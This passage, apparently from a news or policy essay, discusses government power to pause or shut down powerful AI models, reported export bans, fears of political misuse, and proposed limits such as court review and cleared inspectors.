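Le Pogam complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The White House has already restricted access to some models. About a month before Hassabis published his plan, it temporarily banned exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, citing security concerns. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes this as proof that Washington can shut down the most powerful models overnight, and reports that critics fear a standards body would only make this easier. A president could use the power against a company that had criticised him, or halt civilian developers while the armed forces carried on.

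Splitting the power to pause AI systems limits how far a government can use it to punish a company. If an official can order only a short stop, the company loses a few days. A longer pause would need reasons that a court can review, and conditions that apply equally to every developer with a similar model. These safeguards work less well when the government classifies its evidence, because the company can't rebut evidence it hasn't seen. A judge or inspector with security clearance could examine it instead, as long as the official who ordered the stop doesn't choose the reviewer.
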